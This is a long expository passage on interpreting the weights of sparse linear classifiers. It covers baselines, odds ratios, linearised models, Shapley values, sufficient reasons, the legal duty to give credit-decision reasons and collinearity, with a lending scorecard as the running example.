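The rodent model shows how much the choice of baseline can change the weights. Gelman reports each ethnic group's weight relative to the average. The other two columns below give the same weights relative to different baselines.

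| Residents | Relative to the average | Baseline: white | Baseline: Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0 |
| Black | 0.36 | 0.92 | −0.15 |
| Asian | −0.17 | 0.39 | −0.68 |
| White | −0.56 | 0 | −1.07 |

With the intercept adjusted to match, each apartment's score is the same in all three columns, and so is the difference between any two groups. But the weight for Black residents is 0.36, 0.92 or −0.15 depending on the column, so a reader who doesn't know the baseline learns little even from its sign.

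In a sparse classifier, the choice of baseline can also affect the predictions, because the penalty shrinks the weights and so pulls each group towards the baseline. If the groups were of similar size and the penalty removed only the smallest weight, a classifier with a white baseline would treat Asian and white residents alike, while one with a Hispanic baseline would treat Black and Hispanic residents alike. A zero weight on a category means only that the classifier does not distinguish it from the baseline.

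### Products and transformed attributes

Some formulas include the product of two attributes, so that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Gelman fitted a linear regression to a 1992 US survey to predict party identification, from 1 for a strong Democrat to 7 for a strong Republican. It includes income on a five-step scale, ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), and their product. The effect of one more step of income is

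−0.43 + 0.15 × ideology

The effect of income is −0.28 for a very liberal person and +0.62 for a very conservative person. The weight on income alone, −0.43, is the effect for someone with an ideology of 0, which is not on the scale. After Gelman centred and rescaled the attributes, this weight became +0.41, the effect for a person of average ideology. The two versions make identical predictions, but a reader who took the sign of the income weight as the direction of income's effect would draw opposite conclusions from them.

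Squared terms have a similar effect. If a formula contains w₁x + w₂x², one more unit of x changes the score by w₁ + w₂(2x + 1), so the change depends on the starting value of x. Suppose the lender kept the weight of −0.06 on years in the present job and added the square of those years with a weight of 0.002. The first year would then lower the score by 0.058, and the sixteenth would raise it by 0.002.

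A weight is simpler to interpret when it applies to the logarithm of an attribute. If the lender used the natural logarithm of income with a weight of −0.5, each doubling of income would change the score by −0.5 × ln 2, or about −0.35. An increase from $20,000 to $40,000 would change the score by the same amount as one from $100,000 to $200,000.

Additive models replace each product w_j x_j with a curve. Saveliev and colleagues fitted one to the brain and limb data, using an attribute equal to the count of one kind of DNA site minus the count of another. The score rises steeply over part of the attribute's range, so a reader needs a plot of the curve. The attribute can increase through more sites of the first kind or fewer of the second.

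### From scores to odds and probabilities

In logistic regression the score is a log-odds, so adding w to it multiplies the odds by e^w, which is called the odds ratio. One more missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about 2. Twenty more points of credit use multiply them by 2.2, and one more year in the job multiplies them by 0.94. Negative weights have odds ratios between 0 and 1, which can make these weights look weaker than they are. A weight of −0.7, which halves the odds, is as strong as a weight of 0.7, which doubles them.

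Doubling the odds roughly doubles the risk only when the risk is small. The table shows how one more missed payment affects applicants with different starting risks.

| Score before | Risk before | Risk after | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 21.4% | 9.5 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 66.8% | 16.8 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 93.7% | 5.6 |

The missed payment adds 0.7 to both applicants' scores. This raises the risk of the average applicant (second row) above the lender's 20% cut-off, but the risk of the applicant in the first row stays far below it.

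The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is never more than a quarter. One more unit of an attribute can therefore change the probability by at most a quarter of its weight, or 17.5 percentage points for a missed payment. These conversions don't work for a support vector machine, because its score is not a log-odds.

### Linearised additive models

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that these conversions make even a small logistic regression hard to read. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with risks of 10% and 25%, and a model that labels anyone at 50% or above as high-risk. Both learn that some attribute has a weight of 1.61, but neither can tell from the weight alone what one more unit would do to their risk. One more unit multiplies the odds by e^1.61, or about 5. Alice's odds rise from 0.111 to 0.556 and her risk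 to 35.7%. Bob's odds rise from 0.333 to 1.667 and his risk to 62.5%, so only Bob becomes high-risk.

Their remedy is the linearised additive model, which Dervovic, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Log Odds*, had introduced. It keeps the fitted weights but replaces the logistic curve with a straight line:

p = ½ + score / 5.2, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

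The constant comes from finding the sloped line with flat ends that best fits the logistic curve. The ends must be flat at 0 and 1, since otherwise the squared error over all possible scores would be infinite. By symmetry, the sloped part must pass through 0.5 at a score of zero. That leaves only its slope to choose, and the squared error is smallest when it reaches 0 and 1 at scores of about −2.6 and +2.6.

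Dividing a weight by 5.2 then gives a change in probability. The weight of 1.61 becomes 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob. Dervovic and colleagues add this to the original risks to get 41% and 56%. However, the line also changes the starting risks, to 7.7% and 28.9%, so the linearised model actually gives 38.7% and 59.8%. The labels are the same either way. The original and linearised models always give the same label at a cut-off of 50%, because a score of zero corresponds to 50% in both.

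At other cut-offs the two models can disagree. An applicant to the lender who scores −1.5 has a risk of 18.2% on the curve and 21.1% on the line, so the lender would accept the application using the curve but decline it using the line. The line also turns every logistic risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1. For the applicant with a risk of 1.8%, another missed payment doubles the risk on the curve but doesn't change it on the line. AIhub's *Building trust in AI* (2024), a popular account by Dervovic, gives an example with house prices. Between 1,500 and 2,000 square feet, each extra square foot adds 0.2 percentage points to the predicted chance that a house sells for over $300,000. Outside that range, extra space has no effect.

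Dervovic and colleagues measured how linearising affects AUC on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. For plain logistic regression, the typical change was zero. This is weak evidence that linearising is harmless, because AUC depends only on the order of cases, which the line preserves except for ties at 0 and 1. On several datasets, the logistic regression also had an AUC of only 0.5 before linearising. They also tested additive risk models, which replace each numeric attribute with yes-or-no thresholds and add up the weights of the thresholds that a case passes. Linearising these reduced AUC by about 0.003.

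Average calibration error rose by only about half a percentage point, but the additive risk models were already poorly calibrated, with errors above 20 points on the Polish bankruptcy data. The simpler of the two additive risk models pushed about 5% of its predictions to exactly 0 or 1 on a FICO home-loan dataset, and over 80% on data from the lender Lending Club. The Lending Club attributes include money recovered after a default, which makes near-certain predictions unusually easy. A lender would have to check this percentage on its own applicants.

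The team surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at its own firm to test whether people find the linearised version easier to read. It invited 101 people, received 46 responses and analysed the 36 from people who passed the training questions and answered enough of the rest. Participants saw a logistic regression with two attributes, labelled only as Model B, beside its linearised version, labelled only as Model A. After three worked examples, they were given six scenarios in which one attribute changed and had to say whether each output would rise or fall, and whether by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

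In one scenario, an attribute increased by 3.455. Its weight in the linearised model was 0.058, so that model's answer was 0.058 × 3.455, or 0.20. Its weight in the logistic model was 0.301, and the logistic risk rose by 0.13, from 0.088 to 0.214. Another scenario used the same models and the same increase but started from a logistic risk of 0.686. The linearised model's answer was again 0.20, while the logistic risk rose by 0.17.

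Participants judged the direction of change more accurately with the linearised model than with the logistic one, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Many had worked out that the sign of the weight was enough to tell the direction. For the size of the change, the linearised model's advantage was 23 to 50 points. Most answers about the linearised model were correct, while the most common answer about the logistic model was "don't know", followed by wrong answers. Thirteen participants found the linearised model easier to use and one preferred the logistic model, but the largest group chose neither.

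The difference in the size task is large, but the design favoured the linearised model. Participants did not know that Model B was a logistic regression, so even those who knew the formula had little reason to apply it. The instructions also encouraged them to rely on intuition, although they could use a calculator. The survey therefore shows that people struggle to infer the effect of a logistic weight from a few examples when they are not told the type of model. Participants did not have to make any decisions with the weights.

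No one appears to have repeated the survey independently. The later paper *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different misreading, in which attributes that carry no information about the class get credit for the prediction.

Dervovic and colleagues mention one alternative, the average marginal effect, which multiplies the weight by the slope p(1 − p) and averages the result over all cases. If the average slope among the lender's applicants were 0.1, a missed payment would add about 7 percentage points on average. This method leaves the logistic predictions unchanged, but the average can differ greatly from the effect on a particular applicant. A lender can avoid both approximations by printing the risk before and after a change for several starting scores, as in the table of missed payments above.

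## Giving the reasons for a single decision

Someone the lender has declined will want to know which parts of their application led to that decision. The weights alone cannot show this, because they are the same for every applicant. For example, a weight of 0.7 on missed payments does not change the score of someone who has never missed one.

Suppose the applicant uses 90% of their credit limit, has missed two payments and has been in their present job for one year. Their score is

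−3.59 + 0.04 × 90 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.06 × 1 = 1.35

The predicted risk is 79%, far above the 20% cut-off. Of the three products, 3.6, 1.4 and −0.06, the last is misleading as a reason for the decision. It is negative because one year in the job lowers the applicant's predicted risk compared with having just started, but the average applicant has been in their job for six years and gets a reduction of 0.36.

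### Contributions and reference points

The usual remedy is to measure every attribute from a stated reference value r_j:

contribution of attribute j = w_j × (x_j − r_j)

The reference values together form the reference point. The contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the score at the reference point. The intercept cancels because both scores include it.

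The table gives the declined applicant's contributions measured from two reference points. One is the average applicant, with 40% of the limit in use, 0.5 missed payments and 6 years in the job. The other is an applicant with the best possible values, taken here as 0% of the limit in use, no missed payments and 30 years in the job.

| Attribute | Applicant's value | Contribution against the average | Contribution against the best values |
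|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit in use | 90% | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| Years in present job | 1 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| Total | | 3.35 | 6.74 |
| Score at the reference point | | −2.00 | −5.39 |

Credit use comes first in both columns, but the second and third reasons swap places. The applicant's one year in a job is five years short of the average but 29 years short of the best value. For missed payments, the average of 0.5 is close to the best value of zero, so the choice of comparison makes less difference. Both columns correctly describe the same formula, but the first shows why this applicant scores worse than a typical one, and the second shows why they score worse than an ideal one.

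The swap matters because US lenders must tell declined applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. A lender that gives two reasons would name credit use and missed payments from the first column, but credit use and time in the job from the second. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for this rule, describes two acceptable methods in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. One compares the applicant's points on each attribute with the average among all applicants. The other uses the average among applicants who only just passed. Lenders may also use any method that gives substantially similar results. The interpretation does not mention comparing with the best possible values, which gives a different second reason for this applicant.

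Even the two methods in the interpretation can disagree. Suppose the lender's barely accepted applicants, on average, use 50% of their limit, have missed 0.7 payments and have been in their jobs for 5 years. Another applicant has the same credit use and time in the job but has missed one payment. This applicant has a score of −1.19 and a risk of 23%, so the lender declines. Compared with all applicants, credit use contributes 0.40, missed payments 0.35 and time in the job 0.06, so credit use is the main reason. Compared with the barely accepted applicants, missed payments contribute 0.21 and the other two contribute nothing, so missed payments are the only reason.

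Anyone who has to name principal reasons should choose the reference point before seeing the cases and use the same one for everybody. Otherwise they could pick whichever point produced the least awkward reasons for each applicant. They should record the choice in the model's documentation, next to the weights and the cut-off. A lender should also not read much into the order of two contributions as close as 0.40 and 0.35.

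Removing one attribute's contribution also may not reverse the decision. If the first applicant's credit use fell to the average of 40%, their score would fall by 2.00 to −0.65. The risk would then be 34%, and the lender would still decline. If their number of missed payments were also average, the score would be −1.70 and the risk 15%, which is low enough for approval.

### Shapley values of a linear classifier

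An attribute's contribution to the risk depends on the order in which the analyst changes the attributes, although its contribution to the score does not. Suppose the analyst starts with the average applicant, whose risk is 12%, and changes one attribute at a time to the declined applicant's value. Changing credit use first raises the risk by 38 percentage points, while changing it last raises the risk by 45 points, because the applicant is by then on a steeper part of the logistic curve.

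Shapley values solve this problem by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Software such as SHAP applies them to a prediction by treating the attributes as the players. The attributes start out unknown and are revealed one at a time, and each attribute's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when it is revealed.

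The calculation needs a rule for the attributes that are still unknown. The marginal version, which some papers call interventional, draws their values from the whole population and ignores what is already known about the applicant. For a linear score, this replaces each unknown attribute by its mean m_j. Learning an attribute's value then replaces w_j m_j with w_j x_j, and the expected score changes by

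w_j × (x_j − m_j)

This change is the same in every order, so averaging over orders does not alter it. So the marginal Shapley value of an attribute in a linear score is exactly its contribution measured against the average applicant, even if the attributes are correlated. A lender with a sparse linear classifier can calculate this value by hand.

The conditional version, also called observational, instead uses the known attributes to estimate the unknown ones. This can give credit to an attribute with a weight of zero. Suppose the lender's applicants earn $50,000 on average, and the declined applicant earns $20,000. Applicants at that income use 60% of their credit limit on average, compared with 40% for all applicants. Missed payments and time in the job are unrelated to income, to credit use and to each other.

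If we learn income first, the expected credit use rises from 40% to 60%, which raises the expected score by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. Learning that credit use is actually 90% then adds another 1.2. If we learn credit use first, it adds the full 2.0, and income adds nothing because the formula doesn't use it. Averaging the two orders gives 0.4 to income and 1.6 to credit use.

| Attribute | Weight | Marginal Shapley value | Conditional Shapley value |
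|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit in use | 0.04 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Missed payments | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Years in present job | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | | 3.35 | 3.35 |

In the conditional column, income is the third most important reason despite its zero weight, ahead of time in the job.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in health data. Its linear model predicts death within five years among 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index (BMI), but BMI still got conditional credit because it correlates with attributes the model did use. Adding BMI to the explanation also reduced the credit of the other attributes. Conditional values therefore depend on which unused attributes the analyst includes in the explanation.

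Before this paper, researchers had argued about which version was right in general. Some objected that the conditional version gives credit to attributes the model ignores. Others objected that the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible combinations, such as a person with a very low weight and a very large waist. The second objection is weak for a linear score, because the expected score depends only on the mean of each unknown attribute, not on how the attributes combine.

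Chen and colleagues proposed that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions should depend on the purpose, and they tested two cases. An applicant who wants to know how a bank's model treated them needs an explanation that is "true to the model", which is the marginal version. A biologist looking for genes that influence a disease cares little about any particular model and needs an explanation that is "true to the data", which may be the conditional version.

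For the first, they fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loans and let hypothetical applicants reset up to ten attributes to the average, starting with the one with the highest Shapley value. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when applicants followed the marginal ranking. No other ranking could have done better on this test, because resetting an attribute to its average lowers a linear score by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The result therefore does not show that real applicants would find the marginal reasons more useful.

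The gene test was more informative. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. After they fitted a lasso, ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. An elastic net spread credit similarly with marginal values. A biologist can therefore get much of the benefit by using an elastic net instead of a lasso, without giving credit to attributes outside the model.

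Researchers still disagree about which version is the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used software uses the marginal one. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used program for tree models, also default to the marginal version. A reader who sees only "Shapley values" therefore cannot tell which version an analyst used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name its version.

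Papers also disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional values. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, warns that marginal values can mislead when attributes depend strongly on one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports an objection from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that using conditional values confuses association with causation. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) considers marginal values suited to sparse models and conditional values suited to models with highly correlated inputs. A sparse classifier with highly correlated attributes fits both descriptions, so this advice doesn't settle which values to use for it.

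The marginal version is the better choice for giving the reasons behind a lender's decision. The CFPB's interpretation requires reasons to relate only to factors that the scoring system scored, so a lender that named income, which was not scored, would break this rule. The marginal version also needs only the weights and means. The conditional version needs an estimate of how every attribute depends on every combination of the others, and Chen and colleagues had to assume that the attributes were normally distributed to calculate it. The conditional version can credit attributes that the classifier does not use, which is more useful to an auditor who suspects that a classifier uses a proxy for something it does not receive.

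### Attribute values that settle the decision

Logic-based explanations account for the yes-or-no decision an applicant received, rather than dividing the score into contributions. They identify a set of the applicant's attribute values that guarantees the same decision whatever values the other attributes take. If no value can be removed from the set without losing this guarantee, the set is called a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation.

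For a linear classifier, the analyst tests the set by keeping its values, giving every other attribute the value most favourable to acceptance, and checking whether the lender would still decline. The table shows this test for the first declined applicant, assuming credit use can range from 0% to 100%, missed payments from 0 upwards and years in the job from 0 to 30.

| Values kept | Most favourable values for the rest | Risk | Decision |
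|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | No missed payments, 30 years in job | 14% | Accept |
| Missed payments and years in job | 0% of limit in use | 10% | Accept |
| Credit use and missed payments | 30 years in job | 40% | Decline |
| Credit use and years in job | No missed payments | 49% | Decline |

The decision has two sufficient reasons, since no single value is enough to settle it. One is credit use together with missed payments, and the other is credit use together with time in the job. The lender could truthfully give either one. Because credit use is in both, the applicant could reverse the decision by lowering credit use alone to below about 22% of the limit, which would bring the risk under the cut-off.

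Measuring contributions against the best values gives the same answer more quickly. An applicant with all the best values scores −5.39, and the lender declines at −1.386 or above, so the kept values must contribute at least 4.00 in total. Credit use is sufficient with either missed payments (5.00 together) or time in the job (5.34), but missed payments and time in the job contribute only 3.14. For any linear classifier, the analyst can find a smallest sufficient set by adding these contributions, largest first, until the total is high enough. For random forests and neural networks, finding the smallest set is computationally hard.

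*Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example showing that the attribute with the larger weight may not be the one that settles a case. The classifier has two attributes that range from 0 to 1, with weights of −0.8 and 2 and an intercept of 0.05. A positive score means the positive class. In one case, the attributes have values of 0.0526 and 0.3. With the first value fixed, the score is at least about 0.008 whatever the second value is, so the first value alone guarantees the positive class. With only the second value fixed, the score can fall to −0.15, so the second value alone does not guarantee it.

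Their method also covers classifiers that refer borderline cases to a specialist. A sufficient reason for a referral has to keep the score between two thresholds, so the analyst checks the highest and lowest scores that the free attributes allow. On six datasets, the method was up to 286 times faster than Anchors, which searches for similar rules by sampling cases near the one being explained. It also gave shorter explanations and, unlike Anchors, guarantees that they are correct.

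The guarantee depends on the ranges the analyst allows and on the lender's cut-off. If years in the job could go up to 50, an applicant with 90% of the limit in use and two missed payments could have a risk as low as 17%, and the lender would accept. Those two values would then no longer be a sufficient reason, although hardly anyone stays in a job for 50 years. If the lender declined only at a risk of 50% or more, the sufficient reason would have to include all three of the applicant's values, though their contributions would stay the same.

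### Probabilistic explanations

A rule that must hold for every possible applicant is often too long to be useful. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan approval that may need six conditions to guarantee the outcome, including income, employment and citizenship. Probabilistic explanations accept a small chance of error in return for a shorter list. In the same example, income and the debt-to-income ratio might be enough for 98% of the applicants who match on those two conditions, which leaves a relevance error of 2%.

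The lender's classifier accepts an applicant who uses 90% of their credit limit only if they have missed no payments and have been in their job for at least 24 years. If 1% of applicants meet both conditions, independently of credit use, credit use alone explains the decision with a relevance error of 1%. "You are using 90% of your credit limit" is a much simpler reason than either of the two sets, and the lender can say how often it fails. The error rate depends on the population, so it would be higher at a branch with many older customers.

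A list of attributes doesn't show whether each one raised or lowered the model's output. Koriche and colleagues therefore replace the list with a small linear formula that may use at most k attributes and must reproduce the model's output exactly for the person concerned. The model can be of any kind. They code each condition as +1 if the person meets it and −1 if not. In their example, a borrower gets an interest rate of 8%. The formula has a weight of −0.03 on a low debt ratio, which the borrower has, and −0.11 on a credit history of at least ten years, which the borrower lacks. The rate splits into −3 percentage points for the low debt ratio and +11 for the short history.

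This split also has an implicit reference point. Because there is no intercept, the contributions start from an interest rate of zero and a position halfway between meeting and not meeting each condition. The formula reproduces the rate of the borrower it was made for, but it is unsuitable for predicting the rate after a change. For example, it would give a borrower who met both conditions a rate of −14%.

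Finding the formula with the lowest relevance error is intractable when the model is a neural network. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, which is the average squared difference between the formula and the model on random cases near the person, with a scaling factor of one quarter. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

where σ controls how closely the random cases cluster around the person. With two attributes and σ = 0, the cases come from everywhere and the relevance error can be up to four times the fidelity error. With σ = 3, the factor is only 1.1, but the guarantee then covers mainly people who are very similar to the one concerned.

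In tests, two versions of this approach had lower relevance errors than LIME, a popular method that also fits a small linear model around one case. LIME's formulas did not reproduce the model's output for the person they were meant to explain. One version searches for a provably best formula and finishes within seconds on small and medium datasets, while the other is faster but approximate. Neither version adds much for a sparse classifier, because its own formula is already short and exact for everyone. The relevance error is still useful for deciding how many of the classifier's attributes to mention.

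### Legal duties to give reasons

US law requires much less than these methods can provide. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that declines must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of their right to ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the passage under which saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

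According to the CFPB's interpretation, the lender need not give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored and include every principal one, even if its connection with repayment is puzzling. The interpretation gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then declines it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, not from the contributions.

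The notice to the first declined applicant could therefore list only "proportion of credit limit in use", "missed payments" and "length of employment". It need not include any weights, contributions or reference point. A lender with a three-attribute classifier can list everything that counted against an applicant, but with 20 attributes, the choice of reference point can determine which four the notice lists.

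The CFPB had also issued two circulars on credit decisions by complex models. In the first, Circular 2022-03, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it said lenders could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately reflect why they had declined the applicant.

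The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. Under the notice quoted in regreport.info's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025), the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", and the CFPB is not to enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The withdrawal did not remove lenders' duty to give accurate reasons. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which makes no exception for complicated models. But the regulator no longer endorses an explicit warning to lenders that use such models.

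A larger change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes liability for neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not change the section on notices to declined applicants, as the National Consumer Law Center explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A lawsuit seeking to overturn the rule would not affect the duty to give reasons either.

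Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms in May 2026. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page lists no such circular, and Liput's description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. Lenders should therefore rely on the regulation and its official interpretation.

European law requires a fuller explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in her case (C-203/22) that this includes an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result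 from their personal data.

The Court added that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The lender could tell its first declined applicant that it would have accepted them if they had been using 21% of their limit instead of 90%, all else being equal. A list of contributions does not give this information unless someone compares it with the cut-off. If a company argues that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

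Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in C-203/22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person has the final say, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

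The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal covered the chapter that contains those requirements. It did not name Article 86, but that article depends on the same chapter to define "high-risk". A lender therefore has to check the amended text of the Act for the start date.

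## Checking for correlated attributes that distort the weights

If two attributes almost always rise and fall together, there are few cases where one changes and the other stays fixed, so the data provide little evidence about how much weight each should get. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. A classifier with collinear attributes can still predict well, because its predictions depend mostly on what the attributes have in common. But its individual weights can be very large, have unexpected signs, or vary widely from one sample to the next.

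### Two attributes worked out by hand

Logistic regression has no formula for its weights, but linear regression does, so the problem is easiest to see there. Suppose the lender wants to predict how many days late its borrowers will pay over the next year. It uses two attributes, credit use this month (x₁) and credit use last month (x₂), and standardises all three quantities. Let R₁ and R₂ be the correlations of the two attributes with days late, and r their correlation with each other. At the best weights, the prediction error has no correlation left with either attribute, which gives two equations:

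w₁ + r w₂ = R₁

r w₁ + w₂ = R₂

Their solution is

w₁ = (R₁ − r R₂) / (1 − r²) and w₂ = (R₂ − r R₁) / (1 − r²)

If r is zero, each weight equals its attribute's correlation with days late. If R₁ = 0.5, R₂ = 0.4 and r = 0.95, the weights become 0.12/0.0975 = 1.23 for this month and −0.075/0.0975 = −0.77 for last month. The weight on last month's use is negative even though borrowers who used more credit last month tend to pay later. With these values of R₁ and R₂, the weight turns negative whenever r is above R₂/R₁, or 0.8.

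The negative weight is not an error. Among borrowers with the same credit use this month, those who used more last month have been reducing their use, and they pay sooner on average. The same formula in a different form makes this clearer:

1.23x₁ − 0.77x₂ = 0.46 × (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1.00 × (x₁ − x₂)

The first term is the average level of credit use over the two months, and the second is the recent change. The weight of −0.77 therefore doesn't mean that heavy credit use last month is a good sign in general.

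However, the data determine the weight on the change much less precisely than the weight on the level. The weight on the change is (R₁ − R₂)/(2(1 − r)), which here is 0.1/0.1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in R₁ − R₂ by ten. With correlations of 0.46 and 0.44 instead of 0.5 and 0.4, the weights would be 0.43 and 0.03, both positive. In a sample of 100 borrowers, chance typically moves R₁ − R₂ by about 0.03, and so each weight by about 0.3.

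### The same data with a penalty

A ridge penalty of strength λ replaces w₁ with (1 + λ)w₁ in the first equation and w₂ with (1 + λ)w₂ in the second. The table compares several fits to the same three correlations.

| Fit | This month | Last month | Sum of weights | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.23 | −0.77 | 0.46 | 31% |
| Ridge, strength 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 26% |
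| Ridge, strength 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Lasso, strength 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.37 | 0.46 | 29% |
| Lasso, strength 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 24% |

With ridge, the weight on last month's use changes sign at a penalty strength of about 0.19. Raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.25 changes the weight from −0.04 to +0.04, while the variance explained falls only from 25% to 24%. The sign therefore depends on a setting that hardly affects the predictions.

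The lasso at strength 0.1 drops last month's use. Once this month's use has a weight of 0.4, last month's use has a correlation of only 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.02 with the remaining error, which is too little to overcome the penalty. But the lasso prevents the reversal only when the penalty is strong enough. Below a strength of about 0.04, it keeps both attributes and gives last month's use a negative weight.

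Which attribute the lasso keeps can also be arbitrary. If days late has a correlation of 0.46 with this month's use and 0.44 with last month's, the lasso at 0.1 keeps only this month's. If another sample from the same population gives 0.44 and 0.46, the lasso keeps only last month's. Two lenders with similar customers could therefore publish scorecards with different attributes. Refitting on resampled data shows how often the selected attribute changes.

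### From linear to logistic regression

Standard software fits a logistic regression by solving a series of weighted linear regressions. Each case counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted risk, so applicants near 50% count most and those near 0% or 100% count very little. Close to the solution, the two equations above hold approximately if the correlations are calculated on the weighted cases. Collinear attributes can therefore get large weights of opposite sign in logistic regression too, and a ridge penalty again shrinks the difference between them faster than their sum.

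Numbers from a linear regression do not carry over to a logistic regression. The logistic weights are on the log-odds scale, and two attributes with a correlation of 0.95 among all applicants may have a different correlation among the applicants who most influence the fit. Removing an attribute from a logistic regression also tends to shrink the remaining weights somewhat, even if it is uncorrelated with the others. A small change in a weight after a removal is therefore weaker evidence of collinearity than it would be in linear regression.

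### Weights that alternate in sign

With many attributes, collinearity can involve combinations that no single pair reveals. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analyse it by splitting the correlation matrix into eigenmodes. Each eigenmode u_k is a weighted combination of the attributes that has no correlation with the other combinations, and its eigenvalue v_k is the variance of that combination across cases. If R is the list of the attributes' correlations with the outcome, the weights without a penalty are

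w = Σ (u_k · R / v_k) u_k

The modes for the two months of credit use are their sum, with an eigenvalue of 1 + r = 1.95, and their difference, with an eigenvalue of 1 − r = 0.05. The fit divides by these eigenvalues, so it greatly amplifies any link between the outcome and the difference, which barely varies. The difference also has little effect on the predictions, so raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 worsens the fit only 1/39 as much as raising both by 0.1.

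Ridge divides by v_k + λ instead. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier for the difference falls from 20 to 6.7, while the multiplier for the sum falls only from 0.51 to 0.49.

Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation on two physics datasets. The first records the temperature below which each of 21,263 superconductors loses its electrical resistance. Most of its 81 attributes are closely related statistics, such as the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass of a material's elements. The second records how far each of 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid tends to move. Its 60 attributes come from averaging six local properties, such as density, over ten different distances.

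In the first linear regressions, fitted to 500 samples with ten cases per attribute, the weights varied so much that their standard deviations were often as large as their averages. With 200 cases per attribute, the weights became stable, and the models explained about 74% of the variance in both the training and the test data. But neighbouring weights still alternated between positive and negative. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, yet their weights had opposite signs.

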